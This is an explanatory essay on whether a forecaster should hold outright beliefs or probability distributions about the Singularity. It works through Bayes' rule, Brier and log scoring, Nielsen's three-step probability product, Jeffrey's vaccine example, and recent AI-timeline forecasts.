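# Beliefs or probability distributions: how a forecaster should treat speculative hypotheses about the Singularity

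## The Singularity as a set of hypotheses, and how forecasts are scored

The Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines become more intelligent than humans, improve themselves and transform the world beyond recognition. A forecaster asked "Do you believe in the Singularity?" may give a spread of probabilities instead of a yes or no, such as 20% that it comes by 2035, 25% that it comes between 2036 and 2060, 15% that it comes later this century, and 40% that it does not come this century.

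Some listeners think probabilities are the only careful answer, because the evidence leaves the matter open, a plain yes would hide the difference between near certainty and a slight leaning, and anyone can later compare the numbers with what happened. Others find the answer evasive. They asked what the forecaster takes to be true and would rely on when making plans, and a reply that gives every outcome some probability does not tell them. The disagreement is partly about what "believe" means. It can also come from the word "Singularity", which covers several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

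### Three claims and a limit on prediction

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied the mechanism for the Singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make.

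In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this reasoning and gave the event its present name. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, the human era would end, and developments that people had thought were a million years away might arrive within a century.

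The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, broke Vinge's scenario into steps:

1. Machines reach at least human-level intelligence.
2. Those machines rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and end up far beyond humans.
3. This transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

A person can accept the first claim and reject the rest. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across the board, had effectively arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he also dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up". Others doubt the first claim, and Vinge allowed that it might be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers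 supposed or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds are sound. In that case hardware would become very powerful and then level off, and nothing would "wake up". The third claim does not strictly need the first, because Vinge also listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as routes to superhuman intelligence.

In Nielsen's version each step requires the one before it, so a forecaster's confidence must not rise along the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls the general norm No Drop: if one proposition entails another, nobody should be more confident of the first than of the second. It is a mistake to be surer that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five, and it is the same mistake to be surer of a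 machine-made transformation than of the machines. The constraint still allows very different estimates, and Nielsen's own range of probabilities for a reasonable person ran from 0.2% to just over 70%.

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined the levels of machine intelligence more exactly. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also set time limits, "within centuries" for AI and "within decades" for each further step, and made an exception for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research. The time limits matter a good deal to a forecaster because the same person may find superintelligence likely within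 three centuries but unlikely within thirty years.

Vinge also claimed that the Singularity limits forecasting. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. Good had said something similar about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) called this the event-horizon thesis and distinguished it from two others, the intelligence explosion and the view that technology accelerates along smooth curves. The three theses conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that prediction still works after they arrive and that they do not speed up the trend.

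The strong form of the event-horizon thesis is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level. But the example doesn't fully support the thesis, because a weak player who cannot predict the moves can still predict with great confidence who will win. Vinge did not keep strictly to this limit on prediction, and discussed human extinction and several kinds of post-human life. So a forecaster has to separate the question of whether and when superhuman intelligence will arrive from the question of what the world will be like afterwards, and may have much less to offer on the second.

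### Belief, credence and distribution

Suppose a traveller on a train wonders whether they switched off the gas stove at home. If they believe "I switched off the gas", they take that proposition to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out this all-or-nothing scheme, in which a person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or suspend judgement (do neither).

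A traveller who says "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" is expressing a credence, a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, here 0.7. A probability distribution spreads credence over a complete set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, so the numbers add up to 1. The traveller might give 70% to the gas being off, 25% to a burner being alight, and 5% to the gas flowing with no flame. Under what philosophers call the Lockean thesis, whether the traveller should also believe that the gas is off depends only on whether 0.7 is high enough.

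Writers on the Singularity have mostly expressed degrees of belief. Good's "more probable than not" is a credence above one-half. Chalmers explicitly gave a credence of "somewhere over one-half" to human-level AI before 2100, and said he would be surprised if it came within three decades. His two remarks give a rough probability distribution, with little weight before 2040 and more than half before 2100.

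There are three competing views on how a forecaster should treat the Singularity. On the first, a forecaster should only assign probabilities to the ways the future could go, and should neither believe nor disbelieve in the Singularity. On the second, probabilities are not enough, because people need outright beliefs to reason, plan and communicate. On the third, the question is too speculative for either a belief or a probability.

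One writer may admit uncertainty, make a flat prediction and give a probability in the same post. In a 2026 post in the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, the writer says they do not know whether a singularity is approaching, states flatly that humans will soon no longer be the most capable actors in the world, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade below 10%.

### How evidence changes a credence

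Bayes' rule governs how credences should respond to evidence. In its basic form, the new credence in a hypothesis is the share of the old credence in the evidence that also went to the hypothesis. The version in odds is easier to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the credence in the hypothesis divided by the credence in its negation, before the evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

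The traveller's prior odds that the gas is off are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3. A neighbour now looks through the kitchen window and sees no flame. The neighbour was certain to see none if the gas is off, or if it is flowing unlit (credence 0.05). If a burner is alight (credence 0.25), suppose the neighbour had a 10% chance of missing the flame. The probability of seeing no flame when the gas is *not* off is the average of the lit and unlit cases, weighted by credence: (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) ÷ 0.3 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so the posterior odds are 28 to 3, a credence of about 90%.

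The neighbour's report also lowers the credence in a lit burner from 25% to about 3% and raises the credence in an unlit leak from 5% to about 6.5%. The leak becomes more likely because the report is evidence against a lit burner but not against a leak. A traveller who tracked only the probability of "off" would see it rise and miss that the most dangerous case had become slightly more likely.

Two features of the rule matter for speculative hypotheses. If the evidence is about equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, the ratio is close to 1 and the credence hardly changes. If the prior credence is exactly zero, the posterior is also zero, whatever the evidence. According to Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian statistician, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from any new evidence.

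### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is in, a scoring rule turns a stated probability into a measure of error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Lower is better. (Philosophers often put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

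Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. The two measures differ most at the extremes:

| Stated chance of rain | Brier score, rain | Brier score, dry | Log loss, rain | Log loss, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
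| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

A forecaster who is certain and wrong loses at most 1 point on the Brier score and can make up for it on other questions, but log loss gives an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting their actual credence. If someone's credence in rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 to sound more decisive gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The same person would then expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1, and would do best by exaggerating.

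A forecaster's average score over many forecasts reflects two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains in a town on 20 days out of 100, and three people forecast each day's weather.

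Ada says 20% every day. It rains on 20 of the 100 days, so she is perfectly calibrated. But she has only repeated the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so nobody can learn from her when to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.16. Ben says 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. He says 5% on the other 80, and it rains on 4. He is as well calibrated as Ada, and his average is 0.07. Cleo picks out the same 20 days as Ben but says 40% on those and 35% on the rest. She separates wet days from dry ones as well as he does, but her probabilities are so far from the actual frequencies that her average is 0.174, worse than Ada's.

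Each average equals the score for always stating the base rate (0.16), minus a term for resolution (0.09 for Ben and Cleo, 0 for Ada), plus a term for miscalibration (0.104 for Cleo, 0 for Ada and Ben).

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against a new outcome every day, but the Singularity will happen once or not at all. A single outcome is enough to score a forecast of 70%, but not to show whether the forecast was well calibrated. Judging calibration requires looking at the forecaster's record on many other questions, or at narrower questions about AI that will be answered sooner.

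Scoring even one forecast requires agreement on whether the event has occurred, and in 2026 there was none. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). By November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) was describing a similar view among Silicon Valley's leaders generally. The scientist Gary Marcus objected, in remarks quoted by The Week, that none of the executives had defined their claim. The second of the three claims is easier to define because, as Shivam points out, either a system is improving its own successor without a human directing the work or it is not. Altman had written in 2025 only of a "larval version" of that process. But experts can agree on the test and still disagree about whether the world has passed it, as two South African experts did in *SA experts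 split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026).

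## The view that a forecaster should have only probabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this view in *Everything* (2008), his answer when the website Edge asked what he had changed his mind about. He wrote that he has a probability distribution over the ways the world could be, rather than simply believing or disbelieving things, so he changes his mind a little whenever he learns something.

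His example is a friend's birthday. Before she tells him the date, his credence that it is 11 August is 1/365. Once she tells him, it rises to just under 100%, because she might be joking or he might have misheard. If he later forgets the date and remembers only that it was in summer, his credence in 11 August drops to about 1%. In the all-or-nothing scheme, he suspends judgement, then believes, then suspends judgement again. It treats his first and last opinions as the same, although his credence is nearly four times higher at the end.

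Learning can also make a person less sure. Bostrom became moderately more uncertain about the benefits of medicine after reading criticism of the methods used in medical studies, looking up the research behind exciting news reports, and listening to a sceptical health economist. "He still believes in medicine" and "he no longer believes in medicine" would both misdescribe this change. Bostrom says he does not always think in explicit probabilities, but often does when he considers something carefully.

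### The urn with one white ball

In the Minding Our Way essay *The Way of the Rationalist*, by the AI researcher Nate Soares, three travellers meet a woman with a machine that shakes an urn and draws out one ball. The urn holds 99 red balls and one white ball, and she will pay each traveller $10 if the white one comes out. A novice wants the white ball to come out and so believes it will. A student of rationality believes a red ball will come out because most of the balls are red. Their teacher gives white a probability of 1% and red 99%, and says nothing more.

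Soares mainly criticizes the student, who has followed the evidence and will be right 99 times out of 100. The student would have formed the same belief if the urn had held 80 red balls and 20 white ones. The woman normally charges $1 a game. With one white ball, a game is worth 10 cents on average (1% of $10), so nobody should pay $1 for it. With 20 white balls, it is worth $2, so a player should pay, even though red is still much more likely. The student believes "The ball will be red" in both cases, so that belief cannot help the student decide whether to pay.

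Soares also thinks that beliefs make people respond badly to evidence. People ask whether a new fact is strong enough to overturn what they believe, decide that it isn't, and change nothing. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a hypothesis and then finds four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. The first piece lowers the odds from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the hypothesis is still likely. All four lower the odds to 9:16, a probability of 36%. Someone who dismissed each piece as too weak would still believe the hypothesis, even though it is now probably false.

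At the end of the parable, the woman remarks that the travellers seem very sure she told the truth about the machine. The teacher's 1% and 99% add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that the arm does something other than draw a ball. Setting aside 5% for that would have left 0.95% for white and 94.05% for red. A person who avoids the word "believe" can still take a great deal for granted, as a forecaster might by spreading 100% over only the dates and forms of the Singularity they have thought of.

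### Jeffrey's case against accepting hypotheses

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had developed the idea half a century earlier, in reply to Richard Rudner. Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. He assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgement. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such a judgement, but he concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them.

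His reason was that people use the same hypothesis for many decisions. Suppose tests show a 99.9% probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor wants to inoculate children with it, and a vet wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A dose of safe vaccine is worth 1 unit to both. A dose of unsafe vaccine is worth −10,000 units to the doctor and −100 to the vet.

- The doctor's expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9, so the doctor should not use the batch.
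- The vet's expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9, so the vet should use it.

If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the scientist misleads the doctor. If the scientist rejects it, the vet throws away useful vaccine. Jeffrey points out that always applying the strictest standard does not help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone whose decision calls for a looser one. If the scientist instead reports a probability of 99.9%, both the doctor and the vet can choose correctly. Forecasts of AI also have many users. A student choosing a degree and a government planning for emergencies have different things to lose, so no single verdict on whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2035 would suit both.

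Jeffrey argues that a person can decide how to act using credences alone, without treating any outcome as certain. One might object that actions, unlike credences, don't come in degrees, so it may seem that a skater who steps onto a frozen lake has accepted that the ice will hold. But suppose the skater has a credence of 0.8 that the ice will hold, and values an afternoon's skating at 1, a soaking at −1 and staying on the shore at 0. Skating has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the skater should go. If a soaking were ten times as bad, the same credence would give skating an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the skater should stay on the shore.

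By the same arithmetic, it can be rational to act on an improbable hypothesis. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends inquiry against the suspicion that it cannot lead to knowledge. In Jeffrey's reading, if knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is only one in a thousand. Socrates can therefore commit himself to inquiry without believing that it will succeed. Similarly, a person could spend a career preparing for the Singularity while thinking that it will probably never happen.

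The full argument runs as follows:

1. Evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree and hardly ever settles the matter.
2. A credence preserves that degree, while a belief preserves at most the fact that it was high enough.
3. To choose well, a person needs credences and the values of the possible outcomes, and nothing else.
4. So a person who already has credences gains nothing by adding a belief, and loses information if the belief replaces them.

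Critics mostly attack the claim about choice, because real people have too little time and memory to calculate everything from probabilities.

Jeffrey listed difficulties with his own view. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and even with such a theory the calculations would be very hard in practice. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

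Rudner had already objected that a scientist who announces that a hypothesis has probability *p* seems to have accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he still counted this objection among the strongest. His reply works for private credences, because people can have a credence without having a view about it, just as they can have a blood pressure without knowing the figure. It is less convincing for a forecaster who publishes "70%", since publishing a number looks like asserting something.

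### Evidence that is itself uncertain

In *Full Belief*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg found a problem with the rule for changing credences. Bayes' rule, in its usual form, gives a piece of evidence a probability of 1 once somebody has learned it, so using the rule requires full belief in the evidence. But on this view, people should never be certain of anything except truths of logic and the like.

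Jeffrey gave a way around this in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. In his example, a listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a credence of 0.5. After hearing the voice, the listener is 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Nothing has become certain, and the listener could not say what about the voice made the difference.

The change still affects other opinions in a definite way. Suppose the listener's credence that the actor loved Vivien Leigh is 0.9 if he is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Before the recording plays, the overall credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The method works as long as the listener learns nothing new about either man's feelings from the voice, so that the 0.9 and the 0.1 stay the same.

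Much of the evidence about AI is of this sort. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR added that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. A forecaster can spread their credence over that whole range instead of accepting the figure of "twice", work out a forecast for each speed, and average the results. Jeffrey's method therefore answers Kyburg's difficulty, provided people can say how their credences have shifted. Jeffrey did not require them to have an exact number for everything.

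### Nielsen's calculation

Nielsen applied this way of thinking to his three steps towards the Singularity: human-level machines, here within 100 years (A), self-improvement (B) and the transformation of the world (C). Because each step requires the one before it, the laws of probability give

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen did not argue for one value of each. He asked what range a reasonable person could defend, and multiplied the low ends together and the high ends together:

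| Step | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Self-improvement, given human-level machines | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Transformation, given self-improvement | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| The Singularity (product) | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

Nielsen avoided the extremes because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify them. Giving human-level machines a probability of 1% would require some deep insight into how human thought differs from what computers do. Giving them 99% would require ruling out unknown obstacles, as well as a collapse of civilisation, which he considered at least a few per cent likely. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

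Nielsen was testing other people's opinions and did not give his own probability. Someone who calls the Singularity nonsense is implicitly giving it a very low probability. To get below 0.2%, that person must go below Nielsen's range on at least one of the three steps, and others can then reasonably ask why. The calculation also makes it easy to change one part of an opinion and keep the rest. Nielsen wrote before 2011, and a forecaster who now agrees with Jensen Huang that human-level AI has effectively arrived can set p(A) to 1. Nielsen's widest range for the Singularity then becomes 0.02 to 0.81.

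### The objections from Nielsen's readers

An anonymous reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps one counts. For example, superintelligent machines might lose interest in the physical world, so one could split the step from self-improvement to transformation by inserting "the machines care about what happens here". If each half gets the original range of 0.2 to 0.9, the two together range from 0.04 to 0.81. The lower bound for the Singularity then falls from 0.2% to 0.04% without any new evidence.

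Nielsen replied that splitting a step cannot change its probability. If p(C|B) is 0.5, the probabilities of its two parts must multiply to 0.5, however one divides it. He also considered a sceptic who adds four more hurdles between building human-level machines and having them run freely, and gives each a 0.5 probability of being cleared. The probability of clearing all four is then 1/16, which implies a chance of more than 93% that such machines, if built, would stay locked away. Nielsen thought this absurd, because almost no important technology has stayed secret for long, so the sceptic should raise the four probabilities.

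The reader replied that this was exactly the flaw in Nielsen's own method, and was right about this. Dividing a step into smaller ones does not change a definite probability, but it does change the result of a rule that gives every doubtful step a range of 0.1 to 0.9. With ten such steps, the overall probability would range from one in ten billion to 35%. Ignorance alone therefore cannot justify the figure of 0.2%, which rests on Nielsen's judgement about three particular steps. The best support for that judgement is the test he used on the sceptic, which is to multiply the numbers and see whether the result is believable.

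Another reader doubted that people's estimates obey the equation. If people gave one probability for the Singularity and separate ones for the steps, the product would probably not match. People also tend to avoid very low numbers, and if they never go below 1 in 10 for any step, the error grows with the number of steps. This reader would ask only for the final probability. But that answer could be biased too, and a person who gives only one answer has no way to notice. Someone who says 20% when asked directly and gets 1% by multiplying the steps at least knows that one of the estimates needs to change.

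In another comment, a reader reversed Nielsen's reasoning about ignorance. The less people know, the reader wrote, the wider the range of probabilities should be, perhaps from one in a billion to almost certain, and then they can only wait. Such a range may describe how far opinions could differ, but someone whose credence really was one in a billion would refuse to pay $1 for a ticket that paid $100 million if the Singularity came. Few people who say that nobody knows would refuse that ticket. Their ignorance might support having no credence at all, which is different from having a tiny one.

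The objection about Russell's teapot is harder to answer. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot in space, too small for any telescope to find, so nobody could disprove its existence. A reader who thought the Singularity was "tosh" worried that Nielsen's method would give a respectable probability to any such idea just because information was lacking.

Nielsen replied that we know quite a lot about teapots. Astronauts take personal belongings with them, so it is unlikely, but not a one-in-a-million chance, that a teacup has orbited the Earth. A teapot orbiting Saturn would have had to travel on one of very few spacecraft. Engineers closely control the weight of these craft and would have noticed the extra mass before launch or when the craft manoeuvred. He would rather buy a lottery ticket than bet that such a teapot exists. The reader accepted this and became somewhat less dismissive of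 the Singularity.

The reply shows that a low probability can come from knowledge of how something would have to happen, but it does not cover hypotheses for which there is no such knowledge. The laws of probability help a little, because credences in mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. Twenty rival stories about the far future can average at most 5% each, so they cannot all have Nielsen's minimum of 10%. Beyond that, a forecaster needs some reason to favour one story over the others. For the Singularity, Nielsen's reason was that every step seemed possible and nobody had shown which step would fail.

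### Distributions over dates

Many people who forecast AI now publish distributions. In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander set out his own in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and then gave separate estimates for how long later developments would take:

| Development | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
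|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| After AGI, AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | within 3 years | within 10 years | none given |
| After AGI, AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| After AGI, AI could advance technology by a century in one year | within 2 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |

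The estimates for what follows AGI work like Nielsen's p(B|A), with times added. They show that in most of the futures Alexander expects, AI surpasses human geniuses before ordinary workplaces have finished adopting earlier AI, which a plain belief in the Singularity would leave out. Adding the medians in the middle column, 2034 for AGI and ten more years for the last row, does not give 2044 as the median date for that last development, because long delays exceed the median by much more than short delays fall below it. A shortage of computing power could also lengthen both periods at once.

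Alexander also gives reasons for the different parts of the distribution. AGI could come early if AI speeds up AI research, or late if computing power runs short or AI systems cannot learn continuously on the job. He leaves 25% for dates after 2045, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", a possibility the teacher at the urn forgot to allow for.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar allowance when it uses a mathematical model. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident about when AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers. The model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. The group also says its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who wants to know what will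 actually happen has to allow for a slowdown. If a forecast gives 60% without a slowdown, and a reader thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut the figure to 10%, the reader's probability should be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

A distribution over dates should be most useful for planning. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a distribution for when AI would match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to later dates. By this distribution, a government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period. It could instead assign some staff to measures that would work within two years and others to research that would take ten.

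An individual choosing between projects can use the same method. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will arrive before a five-year project is finished and make it worthless. The project's expected value is then 80% of what it would otherwise be. For a one-year project with a 5% chance of being too late, the figure is 95%. If the long project, finished in time, would be worth 1.5 times as much as the short one, it has the higher expected value, 1.2 compared with 0.95. If it would be worth only 1.1 times as much, its expected value falls to 0.88, and the short project is better. Someone who believed that AI would not arrive within five years would choose the long project in both cases, which would be a mistake in the second.

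These numbers can change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, after METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. On those figures, the five-year project would probably finish too late.

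That month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress was much slower than such forecasts implied, using data on how AI performs in everyday work inside OpenAI and Google. Bostrom suggests using a weighted average when experts disagree. A reader who gave 60% weight to a forecast of 50% and 40% weight to a sceptic's forecast of 5% would arrive at 32%.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under one-half. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he calls a plan bad if it assumes there will be more time than this, or if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback in case they come later.

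## The view that a forecaster also needs beliefs

Every probability distribution rests on assumptions. When Kokotajlo gives percentages for advanced AI arriving in this US presidential term or the next, he assumes that terms will still last four years. He could give that assumption a probability too, but the new estimate would rest on further assumptions, and at some point he would have to stop. Some philosophers conclude that people need beliefs as well as credences to reason, plan and talk to each other.

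In her dissertation, *Belief and Credence* (2019), Elizabeth Jackson defends dualism, the view that people have both beliefs and credences and that neither is a form of the other. On the belief-first view, a credence is a belief about how probable something is. Richard Holton thinks that people have beliefs but no credences. If Jackson is right, a forecaster who tried to have only probabilities would lack something useful. If the belief-first view is right, that forecaster would still have beliefs. If Holton is right, the forecaster would be mistaken about their own mind.

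Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, illustrate dualism with the example of a colleague, Rachel. Someone who has seen Rachel's coat in the office believes that she is in, and says so to a friend who casually asks. If police investigating a murder wanted a list of everyone in the building, the same person would say they were fairly confident but not certain that she was there. The person relies on the belief when the stakes are low and on the credence when they are high.

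*The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020) describes an objection that philosophers call the Bayesian challenge. A belief is superfluous if it leads to the same action as the credence, and if it leads to a different action, the person should follow the credence. A dualist therefore has to name something that beliefs do and credences cannot. According to Jackson's dissertation, beliefs let people take a stand on what the world is like, give them a basis for praise and blame, and simplify their reasoning.

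### How beliefs simplify reasoning

The last of these is the most popular answer to the challenge. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), explains that someone who reasons from a belief rules out the possibility that it is false, while someone who reasons from a high credence still takes that possibility into account. For example, a guest who believes that certain cookies are vegan will take them to a vegan brunch, but one who is only 95% sure may read the label first.

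Ruling things out saves a lot of work. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a person who takes seven of the answers for granted has only eight combinations left to think about. In Staffel's own example, a person wants to know how likely it is to rain at a tennis match but has forgotten where the match will take place:

| City | Credence that the match is there | Chance of rain there |
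|---|---|---|
| New York | 48% | 70% |
| Boston | 48% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 4% | 10% |

The full calculation is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1, which gives 77.2%. Someone who takes it for granted that the match is not in Los Angeles can average 70% and 90% and get 80%. This is slightly wrong but much easier to work out.

People can revise beliefs of this kind. A traveller may believe that the bus arrives at 6 pm, then start allowing for delays once a friend explains that being late would be a disaster. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* gives the standard example, in which people rightly conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. A reader of Soares's essay similarly defended beliefs, arguing that a perfect reasoner with unlimited resources would do everything with probabilities, but a person with limited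 memory and attention may do best to treat some things as true and reconsider them when enough evidence turns up against them.

A probabilist can reply that people don't have to believe a simplifying assumption to use it. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and it can do so without believing that nobody will. Staffel distinguishes such suppositions from beliefs. People choose what to suppose, but they usually take things for granted automatically, before they notice. This difference helps the probabilist's case, because readers can correct for a stated assumption. But the reply is limited, because nobody can state every assumption, and the unnoticed ones affect the forecast in the same way whether or not the forecaster approves of beliefs.

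One could also reply that taking something for granted is just having a very high credence in it. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, argues against this with an example of two baseball fans, Sully and Mack. Each has a free choice between two bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that B can never pay less than A, and takes B. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, works out that B is probably better, and takes B too. Weatherson concludes that they reasoned differently and that neither way of reasoning is a rough version of the other. He seems to be right about the psychology, but since both fans chose B, the example shows only that Sully's way is quicker, not that it leads to better decisions.

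Ruling out possibilities speeds up reasoning, but the remaining credences then need adjusting. Once the tennis fan rules out Los Angeles, the credences for New York and Boston should rise from 48% each to 50% each. This is easy with three cities, but Staffel argues that with hundreds of connected opinions it is so demanding that people must be using shortcuts, which can leave them with inconsistent credences. For instance, the fan might raise New York and Boston to 50% each but leave Los Angeles at 4%, for a total of 104%. A forecaster who writes the numbers down can at least check that they add up. A later paper, *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, proposes that people can keep the adjustment manageable by holding outright beliefs about which things influence which.

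### Holton's case against credences

Holton agrees that belief exists to spare limited minds the labour of tracking every possibility, but he also denies that a person can believe *to degree 0.7* that it will rain. He accepts that a person can believe that there is a 70% chance of rain, where the 70% is part of what the person believes.

One piece of evidence comes from experiments in which people read a story about an animal. Some read that it was a dog, and others that it was probably a dog. Both groups gave about the same probability that it chewed slippers. The second group remembered the "probably" but did not use it in their reasoning.

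Holton relies most on the mistakes people make about medical tests. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a scan detects 90% of cancers but gives a false positive for 9% of women without cancer. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? In a survey of experienced physicians who got a question of this form, fewer than one in ten answered correctly, and a third seem to have ignored how rare the disease is. The same information is much easier to use as counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive, so 9 of the 98 women with positive results have cancer, or about 9%. With counts, around half of the physicians got the answer exactly right.

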